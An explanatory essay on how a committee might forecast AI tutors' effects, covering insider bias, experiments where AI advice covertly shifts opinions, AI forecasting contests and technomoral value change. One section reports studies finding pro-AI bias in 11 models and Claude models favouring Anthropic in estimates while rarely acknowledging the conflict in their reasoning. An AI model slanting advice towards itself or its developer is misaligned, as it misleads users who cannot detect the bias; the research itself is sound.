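People who correctly judge that AI speeds up their own work can also overestimate how much it raises their firm's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI made developers more productive at coding, but that the gain did not fully carry through to the software their firms produced. With AI agents, code needed longer reviews and more revisions. Kim, in *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, reports a study of over 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that worked alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, but releases of finished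 software by only 20%.

A developer who forecasts AI's effect on the economy from personal experience will probably start closer to the first number. A teacher who now writes a worksheet in two minutes could make the same mistake in estimating how much more pupils will learn.

### The insiders' problem

The people who know most about a new technology often have a career or money in it, so they have more to lose than outsiders if it disappoints. Employees of AI companies are an extreme case, because they use models that nobody else has seen.

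In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Both figures could be right, since AI research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run, but a committee that heard only the first would get a very different impression of how fast the company was progressing.

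Ignoring the employees would be just as risky. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up the research substantially. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. Employees had been telling outsiders for some time that things were moving fast, and they were right about that.

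METR could only find this out with Anthropic's help, and that help came with a condition. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to point out where they depended on missing evidence, but readers can't check that evidence for themselves. METR gets most of its money from philanthropies and takes none from the big AI companies, although they give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

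OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep AI coding agents for three months. The trade is hypothetical, and OpenAI sells such agents. However, the document also reports that the agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a figure OpenAI could have left out if it only wanted to impress customers.

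A listener can't tell which way to adjust someone's claims about AI just from knowing that the person has a stake in it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Marc Andreessen, who accused some people who warn about AI of wanting regulation to protect their companies from competitors. If he is right, people can profit from alarm as well as from optimism. Andreessen invests in AI, so he has a stake in the argument too.

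Forecasters with no stake in AI can also be wrong about it. The economists who forecast the result of the 2025 trial were mostly academics and doctoral students, while the machine learning experts included staff of leading AI companies. Both groups had a detailed description of the trial and a cash incentive to be accurate, yet they made almost the same wrong forecast. This suggests that self-interest probably wasn't the main cause of their error.

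Fisher and Severini argue that politicians defer to AI experts on questions that technical knowledge can't settle. Whether AI will transform society depends partly on how technologies have spread in the past and how societies respond to them, and an engineer may know no more about this than a historian. An engineer who builds an AI tutor knows what it can do, and perhaps what it will do next year, but a head teacher is better placed to say whether a school would reorganise its timetable around it. However, the company that sells the tutor owns the records of how long pupils use it and when they give up, and politicians may see only what the company chooses to release.

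## How advice from AI shifts opinions and improves forecasts

The committee also learns about AI from AI, through its chatbot's summaries and the AI-written draft of its report. Experiments have found that this kind of help can change people's opinions without their noticing, and that people often accept wrong answers from AI. But consulting AI can also help people forecast more accurately, and AI models now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters.

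### Writing with a biased assistant

In March 2026 the journal *Science Advances* published two experiments on autocomplete by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, with a total of 2,582 participants. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education.

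Some participants wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words at a time from an AI model that the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key. Afterwards, those who saw suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided, or about an eighth of the scale's range.

New arguments don't fully explain the shift. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions still shifted. A committee member who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft could still move towards the draft's position.

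In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with biased autocomplete moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's didn't change. Most of the people who saw the suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

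The researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the senior author, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Williams-Ceci suggests three possible explanations for the shift. People may change their stated opinion to match what they just wrote, infer what they think from what they wrote, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations and measured only short-term effects. If easier recall explains the shift, a committee could probably undo some of it by writing out the opposing case.

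Warnings have worked better in conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss a political subject with a chatbot that usually argued against their opinion. Some first read a short notice saying that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice roughly halved the change in their opinions, a difference of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. It didn't significantly change their general trust in AI. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue didn't significantly increase the protection.

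The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one kind of warning worked. One possibility is that a person arguing with a chatbot can see its case and look for weak points, whereas autocomplete finishes the person's own sentence. If so, a draft report is closer to autocomplete, because the members edit it as their own work.

### Accepting wrong answers

The autocomplete experiments were about contested opinions, so they can't show whether anyone ended up further from the truth. Testing that requires questions with correct answers, such as the seven puzzles that Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

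Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In a later experiment, a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate, even though they were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

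Relying on an adviser that makes mistakes can be sensible. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, compared with about 46% for those who worked alone. On these figures, if people used the chatbot in the same way whatever its accuracy, one that was right only 36% of the time would leave them no worse off, because 31.5 + 0.36 × 39.5 is about 46. However, people with the chatbot were nearly 12 points more confident than those without it, though only about 5 points more accurate.

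AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't be a sensible way to save effort.

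In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In another experiment, access to AI raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When people stood to win 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI got 17% right but still almost never declined to answer.

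Marcoccia and colleagues didn't set out to measure AI's accuracy, and some newer models often answered most of the study's questions correctly. But the committee will face questions that no model can answer reliably. Members who would have written that nobody knows how many teachers schools will need in 2036 may publish a number because a chatbot supplied one.

People can learn which advisers to trust if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for a wrong one with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without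 that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so people were no better than chance at telling a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong.

The committee has the same difficulty with its main question, because it won't know the answer until 2036. It can check a chatbot's summary of a study against the study itself, but a chatbot that writes accurate summaries may still make poor forecasts.

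People may be less swayed by an AI's answer if they have already formed their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. That is far below the 80% in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the tasks differ, and the 80% covers only people who had chosen to ask for help.

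### Does AI advice favour AI?

In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the AI. As far as the committee members know, nobody has instructed their chatbot to promote AI tutors, so they need to ask whether ordinary models favour AI without being told to.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models. They began with 100 requests for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. The requests didn't mention AI, but 75% of the models' five-item lists included it, usually at the top. The share was 41% for investments and close to 100% for subjects to study and companies to start. These results don't establish a bias, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, and it may be a good subject to study.

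The researchers ran a firmer test with salaries, using 2,004 jobs from American government records. They matched AI jobs with others in the same occupation, industry and state. The models' salary estimates were 11.0% too high on average for AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the rest. In 495 of the matched pairs, the researchers also swapped the job titles and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more in the records.

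One weakness is that the records give the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for an occupation and area, rather than each employee's actual pay. If employers pay AI staff well above that rate, the models' estimates may have been closer to real salaries than the comparison suggests. But this can't explain why the models also overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications American colleges awarded in AI by about 28% more than in neighbouring subjects such as cybersecurity. General enthusiasm for computing can't explain that gap either, because it would have raised the estimates for both.

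All 11 models erred in the same direction on both salaries and degrees. This bias may come from enthusiastic writing about AI in their training data. A member who reads a lot of that writing could acquire the same bias without using a chatbot.

AI models' forecasts about AI can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

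A model might reasonably have taken this as a question about one company's prospects, but that doesn't explain the results for a second question, which asked whether any company would reach AGI with language models. The researchers quoted a critical social media post and changed only the company it tagged. Two Claude models gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic.

Claude's reasoning about the bubble often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely acknowledged its effect on the estimate. A person who asks once can't detect this kind of bias, because it appears only when somebody asks the same question many times with different company names. Betley and colleagues note that many of the effects were small, and that comparisons between companies are unfair because they developed most of their tests on Claude.

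The committee should be especially careful if it uses AI to compare AI systems. Betley and colleagues had AI agents grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports a related tendency in newer models, which may now consistently express more trust in algorithms than in human experts, though their actual choices show weaker signs of this preference.

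If AI advice changes people's opinions and also favours AI, it probably makes their forecasts about AI too favourable. But this is an inference from two separate sets of experiments. The persuasion experiments were about other subjects, and the tests of pro-AI bias measured what models wrote, not what readers then believed. The combined effect could be modest. If a chatbot's figure is 10% too high and a forecaster settles halfway between it and an accurate estimate, the forecast is 5% too high, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most ten-year forecasts.

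The closest thing to a direct test is one question in an older experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024). In November 2023, participants forecast how many AI papers would appear that December on arXiv, a website for new research. People with a capable AI assistant had an average error 56% smaller than people with a weak one that gave no forecasts. The capable assistant's own forecast was 55% too low, so it didn't exaggerate the amount of AI research. The advice helped here, but forecasting a count of papers five weeks ahead is very different from forecasting the future of schools. Researchers could test the inference properly by asking people to forecast AI's effect on jobs, giving a random half of them AI advice, and comparing the answers.

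### More accurate forecasts

Schoenegger and colleagues put six questions to 991 people, including the one about AI papers and others about share prices, the rouble and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. Each participant got one of three assistants. The researchers told the first to reason like a superforecaster, for instance by starting from how often similar events had happened, and the second to ignore such frequencies and be overconfident. The control group's assistant was an older, weaker model told not to forecast.

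| Average error (lower is better) | Weak assistant | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The careful assistant reduced people's forecasting errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. The second result is surprising because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. For example, it forecast nearly six times the true number of migrants.

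One question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network accounts for some of this. Many people seem to have confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and those with the overconfident assistant made this mistake less often. Without that question, the careful assistant did better, with a reduction of 41% against 29% for the overconfident one. But the researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so this comparison deserves less weight than the original one.

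Even a badly instructed assistant seems to have helped forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues think discussing the question numerically may have been useful in itself. People may also have ignored the assistant's most absurd figures. More and less skilled forecasters gained about equally, although the researchers had only a rough measure of skill. The experiment can't show whether people would have done better without AI, because the control group also had a chatbot.

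These assistants used a model from 2023. Schoenegger and colleagues pointed out that human help might not stay useful for long. In chess, a person could improve a computer's play for about ten years from 1994, but after that computers were much stronger than people.

### AI in forecasting contests

AI may be overtaking people at forecasting. In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both, Metaculus's own bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

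Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes another Metaculus comparison, in which AI was still far behind the professionals in May 2026. Pooling ten bots may explain part of the difference between the two results, because some of the bots' errors cancel out.

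It also points out that forecasting scores have no absolute meaning. Someone can get a perfect score by predicting sunrises, which takes no special skill, so researchers have to compare forecasters on the same questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters this way. In figures from October 2025, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). The best AI models have probably closed that gap since.

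*The copier line* identifies a weakness in part of that comparison. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as a probability. Of 527 forecasters compared with the prices they saw, 442 scored worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster could have matched or beaten most of the others by copying the price, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement. The committee needs independent judgement because it has no market price to copy when forecasting how many pupils will have AI tutors in 2036.

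Contests about future events avoid a problem with many tests on past ones, where a model may have read the outcome in its training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this "parametric leakage". They also found that AI language models aren't always worth their cost. In one set of tests, researchers removed the language model from several systems that forecast series of numbers, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. For a series with a steady trend, a committee may do just as well with the simple formula that was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament.

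### The cost of sharing an adviser

A committee usually hopes that its members' errors will partly cancel out. They cancel less if everyone consults the same AI.

Suppose n people make forecasts that are right on average, each with a typical error of σ (the standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ is 0, one person's error says nothing about another's, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of their average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, divided by n²:

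[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The typical error of the average is the square root of this. Adding people shrinks (1 − ρ)/n towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged. The table gives the typical error of the average, in percentage points, when each person's typical error is 20 points.

| Number of people | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
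| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people do only about as well as three independent ones, and another 9,900 would add almost nothing.

Advice from AI can still improve a committee's average forecast, even if it makes members' errors more correlated, as long as it makes each member accurate enough. Suppose it cuts the typical individual error from 20 points to 15 and raises the correlation between errors to 0.3. The average of a hundred forecasts then has a typical error of 8.3 points. Without AI, fully independent members would achieve 2 points, but committee members are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and hear the same witnesses. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.2, their average would have had a typical error of 9.1 points without AI, so the advice helps. With these figures, AI improves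 the committee's average whenever the correlation without it is above about 0.16.

Schoenegger and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would make the group less accurate by making people's forecasts too similar. They found no consistent loss of accuracy. Across all six questions, the error of the group's median forecast was 0.55 with the weak assistant, 0.52 with the careful one and 0.41 with the overconfident one. Without the Bitcoin question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28, respectively.

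The last of these figures is a reason for caution, because on those five questions the overconfident assistant nearly doubled the error of the group's median even though it made individuals more accurate. We would expect this if the assistant replaced large errors in different directions with smaller errors in the same direction. But this is only one result from five questions, and the careful assistant produced no such increase.

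Members could consult models from different companies, which might partly cancel out biases such as Claude's towards Anthropic. This would not remove the overestimates of AI salaries and degrees, because all 11 models made them.

### From short questions to long ones

The contests reward forecasts that somebody can check within months. A typical Metaculus question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla's earlier deliveries are a good guide to this, and little can change in three months. The number of pupils with AI tutors in 2036, however, depends on products, laws and school budgets that don't exist yet.

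A good record on short-range questions shows that a forecaster can find relevant evidence, give sensible probabilities and avoid being swayed by a good story. Those skills help with long-range questions too. But nobody has measured how much of a good forecaster's advantage remains over ten years, and short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not help choose between people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

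Matching superforecasters is also a weaker reason to trust an AI model's forecasts about AI than about most subjects, because superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. A model with the same overall score could make the same mistake, or it could have the opposite bias, as the salary estimates suggest. Its average score over hundreds of questions about elections, prices and car sales wouldn't show which. The committee would learn more from its record on AI questions alone, especially those about how many people use a product and what happens to their work.

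No AI model will have a ten-year forecasting record while people are still using it, because developers replace their models much faster than that. Researchers can't fairly test a current model by asking it to forecast 2026 from what people knew in 2016, because its training data covers the years in between. They could train a new model only on older text, which would provide some evidence about the method. But they would still have to assume that today's models, which were trained on different text in a different way, are equally good at forecasting ten years ahead.

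Members will be tempted to judge a long-range forecast by its explanation when they have no track record to check. Xu and colleagues warn that an AI model can give a coherent chain of reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion, which is especially hard to notice in forecasting because the outcome is unknown. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and chatbots were no more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, except with people who were already confident of their own answer.

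The committee can rely less on explanations by asking for forecasts it can check sooner. A model that predicts 60% of pupils will learn mainly from AI tutors by 2036 should also be able to predict the share for each of the next two years. Errors in those predictions would give the committee an early reason to doubt the longer forecast, although accurate ones couldn't rule out a later change in the trend.

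The committee can't use early figures like these to test its claim that pupils will be better off. If a member's opinion on that had shifted, as opinions about standardised tests did in the autocomplete experiment, the member probably wouldn't know it.

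## How a technology changes the values used to judge it

People's values can also change because they have lived with a technology for years, without any adviser or campaign arguing for the change. Before mobile phones, a person who left the house was out of reach and owed nobody an explanation. Now someone who doesn't answer for a day may have to apologise.

Philosophers use the term technomoral change for a change in moral norms and values that a technology brings about. If AI tutors change the values of schools in this way, the people who judge the tutors in 2036 will apply different standards from the committee's. The committee says that pupils will be better off, so it has to decide by whose standards.

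### How technologies change moral norms

Most people follow moral routines without thinking about them. For example, they don't deliberate about whether to kill an annoying colleague. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, calls these routines "cold" morality. They become "hot" ethics, meaning open reflection and argument, when they stop working or conflict with each other. New technologies often cause this, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether people will keep the old norm.

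Some technologies change norms by adding options. Parents once had no say in whether their child was born with a severe inherited disease. Doctors can now test embryos before implanting them, so parents who decline the test have made a choice, and other people may ask them to justify it. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Swierstra adds that people sometimes acquire a duty to do something once it becomes possible.

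Other technologies change the consequences people face for their actions. Insulting a neighbour to their face may start a long quarrel, but someone who insults a stranger from an anonymous account risks almost nothing, and the norm of politeness is much weaker online.

Technology can also change what people expect of each other, as mobile phones did, and who has power over whom. American car salespeople used to know far more about prices than their customers and often lied to them. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that salespeople bargained more honestly once customers could compare dealers' prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone.

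Finally, technology can change how people see an action. Swierstra remembers when offering guests a cigarette was good manners. X-rays and computer analysis of health statistics then helped show that smoking is harmful, and a host who offered cigarettes today would shock people.

A single technology, such as an AI tutor, can do all of these things. It lets pupils get help at midnight and makes it less embarrassing to admit they don't understand. It may weaken a teacher's authority, and it can show parents a record of every mistake their child makes.

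Swierstra compares morality to a force field in which values pull against each other. Technology makes some of them pull harder, but rarely replaces one with another. Before the contraceptive pill, for example, most Dutch family doctors discouraged contraception, partly because the available methods were unreliable and a failure could lead to an illegal abortion. The pill was reliable, so the same concern about abortion now gave doctors a reason to prescribe it.

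The force-field picture also makes value change harder to measure. According to Swierstra, people mostly agree on which values matter but differ over which should take priority when they conflict. Nearly all parents surveyed in 2036 will probably say that children should learn to think for themselves, as they would today. Researchers would learn more by asking how many exam marks parents would give up for it.

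### A second version of the Collingridge dilemma

In 2019 the philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek applied the Collingridge dilemma to values. People who evaluate a technology early use values that the technology may soon change. If they wait until their values have changed, the technology is already part of daily life and hard to alter.

Better forecasting can't solve this version of the dilemma. Suppose the committee could watch an accurate film of a school day in 2036, showing children working quietly with AI tutors and hardly ever arguing with a teacher or each other. Members might find this sad, while the children and their parents found it normal. The committee would then know what was going to happen, but it would still have to choose between its own standards and those of the families.

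Kudina and Verbeek tried to avoid evaluating a technology too early or too late by studying how people talk about it when they first encounter it. Their example was Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small screen that Google began selling to early users in 2013. They narrowed 2,064 online comments to 96 and examined what the commenters meant by privacy.

*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) explains that the usual definition of privacy, control over information about oneself, didn't fit the new practices around Google Glass. Other ideas of privacy concerned how people experience and remember events, behave in public, communicate, and form an identity. For example, someone may object to a friend filming a birthday dinner because they want an evening that nobody is recording, even if they don't care who sees the film.

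Ninety-six comments can show that a meaning exists, since one clear comment is enough for that, but they can't show how common it is. Even with a random sample of 96, an estimate that half of people hold some view would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, and people who comment on gadgets online are unlikely to be typical of everyone else.

One set of comments also cannot show that Glass changed anyone's idea of privacy, because the commenters may have had all these ideas already. To show a change, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they encountered the device. The study is more useful as a source of questions. For example, a committee that read what pupils and parents write about AI tutors might find a concern its own survey would have missed.

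### Values become uncertain before they change

Nickel and colleagues think Swierstra's account is incomplete because routines can change without upheaval. They imagine people calmly adopting new sexual norms within a year of the pill's arrival, much as they would adjust to city life after moving from the country. Upheaval can also come without a change of routine, since a chip that let parents select their children's characteristics could disturb people before anyone had used it.

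Nickel and colleagues think the missing element is moral uncertainty, when people don't know which values apply to their situation or how to apply them. This is different from anger or a struggle for power. When carmakers used software to cheat emissions tests, many people were furious, but they had no doubt that cheating was wrong. Nickel and colleagues looked for signs of moral uncertainty in three historical cases.

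The first example is the home pregnancy test, which reached the market in the late 1970s. Until then, a woman who wanted medical confirmation had to go to a doctor, so the doctor learned the result before she did. Some doctors thought women couldn't carry out or read the test correctly, and in 1976 a practitioner called for laws to restrict these "potentially dangerous kits". Couples were unsure what to make of the test. One man recalled that when his wife handed him one wrapped in a bow, he was puzzled and sniffed it.

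Women could use the test in private but had to buy it in public. Health officials, advice books and women's magazines implied that its users were promiscuous, and many women travelled to another town to buy it. As the movement for reproductive rights succeeded, people came to see buying the test as a woman taking charge of her own body.

After American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, different people were uncertain about different things. By some estimates, effective contraception cut the yearly chance of an unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%. Unmarried students had to work out what they thought of casual sex now that it was much less risky. Staff at a Californian university debated whether the campus health service should supply the pill, and doctors disagreed about whether prescribing it for social reasons counted as medicine.

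Many Black women distrusted birth control programmes because clinics had a history of coercion, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. Anyone who asked in 1965 what society as a whole thought of the pill would have missed most of this.

The third case is brain death. From the early 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating when the brain showed no activity. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he answered that doctors would have to define death. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement, one reporting that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive and the other that they could withdraw treatment.

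Surgeons had a further reason to want to know whether a patient whose heart was still beating could be dead. They had carried out the first successful kidney transplant in 1954, and organs from such patients were much more likely to work. A conference in 1966 couldn't agree on whether to redefine death. Two years later a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for brain death, which most doctors soon accepted. The rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead did not change. A survey about that rule would have found no change in values, although surgeons could now take vital organs from people whom earlier doctors would have considered alive.

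In all three cases, people were confused well before they settled on a new norm. With brain death, the confusion lasted ten to fifteen years. This suggests that the committee could look for confusion as a sign that a value is unsettled, such as teachers being unable to decide whether using an AI outline for an essay is cheating. The confusion would not show where the value will settle.

But three cases can't show how reliable the sign is. Nickel and colleagues chose them partly because good records existed and other scholars had discussed them, and people had described each one as a revolution. Nobody has counted the technologies that caused the same confusion and then changed nothing. The sign can also come late, since the records of uncertainty begin up to several years after each technology appeared. It may not come at all. Nickel and colleagues suspect that social media divides people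 into groups that are each sure of their own values, so the disruption happens without much uncertainty or shared discussion.

### Paul's argument about transformative experience

A committee that correctly predicted how values would change would still have to decide which values to judge the technology by. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised this problem for individuals in a 2014 book that begins with an offer to become a vampire. Suppose your friends have already accepted. They say their new life is wonderful and that no human could understand it, but they are vampires now and may like things that would horrify you.

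The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience teaches a person something they could only learn by having it, and changes their core preferences. Paul argues that each of these causes trouble for the standard method of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't know what being one is like, so they have no value to put into the sum. Even if they did know, they would still have to choose between their present preferences and the vampire's.

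Paul thinks having a first child is a real choice of this kind. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what your new life and preferences would be like.

As Bykvist and Stefánsson note in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Paul concludes only that these choices can't be rational under a particular model of rational choice, which she regards as the standard one in our culture. A reader who is sure that people can sensibly decide to have children could treat her argument as a reason to change the model.

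*Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (2019) accepts that Paul is partly right about small choices, such as whether to try a safe new food when nothing else important is at stake, but calls the argument less convincing for large ones such as parenthood. Having a child matters for much more than the experience, whereas the value of trying a food depends almost entirely on the taste.

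Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, makes a similar objection using the case of Mike May, who had an operation in 1999 that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. May couldn't know beforehand what seeing would be like, but he could know that it might make him less dependent on other people, which is a benefit however seeing feels. He could also ask others who had gained their sight, and consider how likely he was to find it thrilling, confusing or frightening, all of which he had felt before. Chang argues that this is enough to estimate a rough value, which is often all a rational choice needs. Becoming a vampire is a rare exception because it might involve abilities that no human has used.

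By this standard, AI tutors are much more like May's operation than like becoming a vampire. Adults know what it is like to get patient help, and to be stuck while the teacher is busy with someone else. They can also value a child's ability to read without knowing how it feels to learn from an AI.

These points help more with ignorance about the experience than with a change of values. A committee member might think it a serious loss if children seldom learned together, and a twenty-year-old in 2036 might not see why it mattered.

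### How much weight later values should get

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person making a transformative choice should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves, and add up the results. If they don't know what their future values will be, they can estimate how likely each possibility is, perhaps from what happened to other people who made the same choice.

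Suppose that keeping schools as they are is worth 0, and adopting AI tutors is worth −10 by present values and +20 by the values people will have after ten years of using them. If later values get a weight of w and present values get the rest, the overall value of adoption is

−10(1 − w) + 20w = 30w − 10.

Adoption has a positive value only if w, the weight given to later values, is more than one third. With equal weights, adoption is worth +5, so the committee should favour it. If later values get a quarter of the weight, adoption is worth −2.5 and the committee should reject it. Members could agree on every fact about AI tutors and still reach opposite conclusions because they chose different weights.

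The threshold also depends on assumptions that nobody can easily check:

| Assumption about later values | Weight they need for adoption to win |
|---|---|
| They will certainly value adoption at +20 | More than 1/3 |
| They are as likely to stay at −10 as to reach +20 | More than 2/3 |
| They will reach +20, but each later point is worth half a present point | More than 1/2 |

The last row illustrates one of Paul's objections to Pettigrew, that people may have no common scale for comparing values before and after a transformation. Someone who has come to love a technology may say it is worth 20, but it is hard to tell whether they care twice as much as the person who said −10 or just use bigger numbers.

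According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self as somebody else. This objection is much weaker for a committee, because many of the people who will live with its decision are other people, including some pupils of 2036 who haven't been born yet.

Judging a technology entirely by present values, or entirely by later ones, is unattractive. A society that counted only its present values could refuse every technology that offends it now, including ones that later generations would be glad to have, such as the home pregnancy test. If only later values counted, almost anything would be acceptable as long as it made people like it, including a drug that left them content with whatever happened to them.

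Later values also depend on the decision. In the example, a society that adopts AI tutors comes to value them at +20, while one that refuses them may keep its present values and still rate adoption at −10. Each society would then approve of its own choice, so asking people afterwards whether they are satisfied wouldn't show which choice was better.

### What a society can learn from early adopters

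A society can let some schools use AI tutors while others wait, and people whose own values haven't changed can look at the results. They can see whether pupils read better, sleep less or have fewer friends, and ask pupils and parents what surprised them. This gives the committee some of the information that is unavailable to the person in Paul's vampire example, who must decide alone whether to accept a complete change that can't be reversed.

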